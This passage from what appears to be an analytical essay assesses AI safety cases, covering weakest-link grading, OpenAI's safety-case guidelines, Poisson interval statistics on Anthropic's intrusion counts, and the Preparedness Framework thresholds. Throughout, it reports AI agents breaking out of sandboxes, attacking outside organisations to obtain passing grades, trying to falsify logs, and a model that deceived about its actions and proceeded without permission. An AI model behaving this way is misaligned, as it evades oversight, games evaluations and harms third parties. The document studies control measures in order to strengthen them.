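The rule has limits, most of which Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The grades are ranks, so they don't give a probability that the system is safe, and strong grades on every dimension don't prove that the dimensions are sufficient together. The rule can also wrongly exclude redundant controls. If either of two filters would be enough, the failure of one doesn't invalidate the argument, so a reviewer who applied the rule to each filter separately would leave both out. The reviewer has to grade the pair as one source of containment and check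 whether a single fault could disable both.

A developer with a weak grade can add another control, such as a hardware cut-off, instead of improving the evidence about the model. The claim then depends on the cut-off, so different evidence is necessary. Singh and colleagues don't automatically raise the grade for adding it. The developer has to show that the cut-off works, acts in time, and doesn't rely on the same sensors or command path as the system it is supposed to stop.

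They also consider the effect of tampering with evidence. Falsified records inflate the verdict only if they raise the lowest necessary grade, so tampering with logs matters most when the logs are the weakest support for the claim. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records in July. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use, and much of what it claims about the incident depends on this being true.

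### Who has to make the case?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

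According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. Under the guidelines, developers should provide evidence about training, containment and monitoring. To test containment, they should use saved versions of the model being trained to attack the sandbox, the systems around it and every service the model could access. The guidelines' example of such a service is an internet cache, one of the routes OpenAI's agents used in May. Developers should also store transcripts where nobody can edit them later.

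The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) gives the fullest account of the review procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

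The guidelines also require a plan for pausing all related runs as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. This requirement is the one most relevant to containment failures. Under such a plan, OpenAI would have had to reconsider the isolation of its tests before restarting them on July 7.

One weakness of the proposal is that most of the reviewers work for the company that pays for any delay. It helps that any senior reviewer can veto alone and that auditors must get enough access to check the argument. In the independent commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the proposal would be enough but calls it "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI really implements all of it.

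By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement them. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the assessors, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

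The claim about detectability is more important than its last place in the list suggests. If OpenAI could not detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence that no model had attempted it. Under the weakest-link rule, the claim about internal use could then be no stronger than the evidence on detectability. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion. thezvi also points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

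Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already helped write a 2024 safety case template for an "inability" argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm with a cyberattack. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by researchers at AISI and Redwood Research, instead assumes that a model might try to steal data and examines whether the controls would stop it. The argument depends on three conditions: the testers have brought out the model's full ability to get past the controls, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer makes cautious predictions from the results.

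An inability argument gets weaker with each more capable model, even if nothing has escaped. A control argument can still hold for a more capable model, but only if someone uses that model to repeat the attacks on the controls.

### What do three intrusions in 141,000 runs tell us?

A developer might prefer to support a safety case with its record. Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests in July found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 47,000. With so few incidents, the true rate could be quite different. If the incidents were independent and equally likely in every run, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

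The lower end of the usual 95% interval is an expected number of 0.62 incidents, at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. The upper end is 8.77, at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Dividing both by 141,006 gives a range from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000.

Even if the assumptions were right, this would be a poor basis for claiming that the tests are safe. At the central rate, another 100,000 runs would produce about two incidents on average, with only a 12% chance of none.

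The count itself also needs correcting. Anthropic grouped the intrusions by the organisation affected, but a rate per run should use the six runs involved:

| What is counted | Number | Central estimate | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, by organisation | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| Runs with an intrusion | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |

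The second row's apparent extra precision isn't justified, because the four runs that reached the same organisation had much the same cause and so aren't four independent pieces of evidence.

All six runs also depended on the mistake that left the test machines online. If the safety case is about how often such a mistake happens, each separately configured environment counts as one trial, and there are far fewer than 141,006 of those. Suppose Anthropic had used ten environments and one was left online. The 95% interval for the share of faulty environments would run from about 0.3% to 45%, which is too wide to tell us much. Another 100,000 runs in the same ten environments would not narrow it.

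The 141,006 runs also include ones with no route to the internet, in which Claude could not have reached anyone. The overall rate is the chance that a machine has internet access multiplied by the chance that the model, given access, enters a stranger's system. Closing the network brings the first chance close to zero but doesn't change the second, which is the one that matters for deployment, where agents often have internet access on purpose. AISI's July exercise gives some idea of how high the second chance can be. Its agents had internet access, and 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, included unsanctioned actions against outsiders. That is nearly two thousand times the overall rate, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because AISI used different tasks and counted a wider range of actions.

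A carelessly chosen denominator can make the record look almost perfect. Anthropic later extended its search to 481 million transcripts and had four known cases in total. That is about one case per 120 million transcripts, but presumably very few of those transcripts involved an agent that was trying to hack something and had a way out.

The interval doesn't allow for incidents that a search misses, either, as Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case.

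Finally, the runs involved several models, and the safety case has to cover the next one. A record of failures is most useful when the system stays the same, but frontier models change every few months. Someone who averaged the results of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulated supply-chain test would have predicted that GPT-6 Astra would complete attacks in about 3% of runs, but it did so in 29.2%.

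Singh and colleagues rank confidence about rare events fourth among the 15 technical problems with evidence from sandboxes. They recommend using intervals that allow for dependence between runs and stating clearly which events the test could have produced. They think a smaller test with such a statement and a record of its failures can be more informative than a larger one with only an average success rate.

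### What does a failure under test say about deployment?

A failed test is evidence about deployment only to the extent that the test resembles deployment. In July, customers were using the same GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI was testing, but under very different conditions. Some of the agents under test ran without classifiers, worked on tasks that were sometimes impossible, and could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the message board. In these respects the test was harsher than ordinary use. But customers give agents live internet access and real accounts, which OpenAI had tried to withhold from the agents under test.

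OpenAI argues that the protections in its products would have made a large difference. It measured a more than hundredfold fall in attacks on infrastructure with its production set-up. It also cites a trial of "auto-review" on a sample of the July transcripts. Auto-review uses another model to check risky actions before an agent carries them out, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

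These results are encouraging, but OpenAI describes them as preliminary, and it designed the experiments after the event. It writes that the tendency to attack "can drop" this far, which suggests the best result rather than a typical one. One passage of its report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT set-up and another to the set-up of Codex, its programming agent, so it isn't clear which product the figure describes. OpenAI recommends auto-review to customers, but not all of them have it. The evidence therefore supports a claim about customers who use the protected set-up, but not about those who connect the model to other software with different instructions.

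OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is reasonable evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat, but weaker evidence that they would catch something new, because OpenAI improved them after studying this incident.

In the small safety case, the claim supports monitoring but not response, and the isolation sub-claim is still broken. Agents got back onto the internet on July 8 and obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11, so an alert "more than a day" before that could still have come almost two days after they regained internet access.

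How much a failure matters for deployment depends on which protections the deployment case relies on. In November OpenAI said that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during research, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As models gain wider access, their alignment and the controls built into products become more important. A flaw in the research sandbox therefore weakens the case for training more than the case for release. If a model will attack strangers, that weakens the case for release more, because a customer's computer may have no comparable sandbox around it.

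A case for release can therefore fail without any containment failure. OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, it was more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI distinguished this model from the ones whose training it had paused after the DNS bypass.

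### Did the July models cross OpenAI's Critical threshold?

The July intrusion also started a dispute about what the models were able to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous hacking ability. A model is "High" if, for example, it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning systems with fairly good defences. There are two ways for a model to count as "Critical":

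- With tools but without human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish.

OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

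In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, a Fortune article published on July 25, Nolan (2026) quotes several people who thought the models had reached the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the research model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, agreed that it did on a plain reading, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question but promised a technical report.

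Johnson also gave the best reason for doubt, which is that "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than those used against Hugging Face, such as flaws that give an attacker control of the core of an operating system. OpenAI's later report partly supports this doubt. Agents did gain that kind of control over one of OpenAI's servers on July 19, but through a flaw that was already public. The known evidence also covers only a few systems, not "many" critical ones.

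The July events fit the second way of being Critical better. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they devised the plan themselves to get a passing grade. Whether the target was well defended is debatable, but OpenAI concluded in its own report that such agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". However, the threshold describes what "a model" can do, whereas hundreds of agents shared their discoveries and got further together than any one of them probably would have. The framework's definition doesn't specify whether a group counts. A group should count if the purpose is to anticipate harm, because a developer or an attacker can easily run hundreds of copies.

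The label would have changed little for the research model, because OpenAI stopped all training and use of it on the day the article appeared. It would have mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were using, although that model was responsible for only a small part of the attack. On August 7, OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have Critical capabilities and applied its strictest controls to it.

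An escape doesn't by itself settle whether a safety case holds, because what it shows about a model's capability depends on how hard the barrier was to defeat. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real organisation without defeating any barrier, while GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks from behind a closed network without reaching anyone outside it. A weak model can escape if its sandbox is bad, and staying contained doesn't show that a model is weak.

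A safety case should state its assumptions about the model's capabilities. OpenAI's restart on July 7 made sense only if its agents could not find another unknown flaw in the package service. That assumption was false, so the containment case failed whether the correct label for the model was High or Critical.

A similar assumption was already in dispute. According to Nolan, safety experts argued in February that OpenAI had failed to apply required safeguards against misalignment to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for hacking. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do so. Johnson argues that the models in the July attack plainly could act this way. OpenAI could therefore no longer use the same reason to leave the safeguards off later models, though this doesn't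 prove that it was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

On December 1, a Greek news report described a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that would connect the two questions in a more orderly way. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggests that the first safeguard requirements focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal doesn't settle how the requirements would be enforced. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure a model's ability to break out of a sandbox, so a developer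 would still need to have the new model try to break out of its containment before relying on the old safety case.
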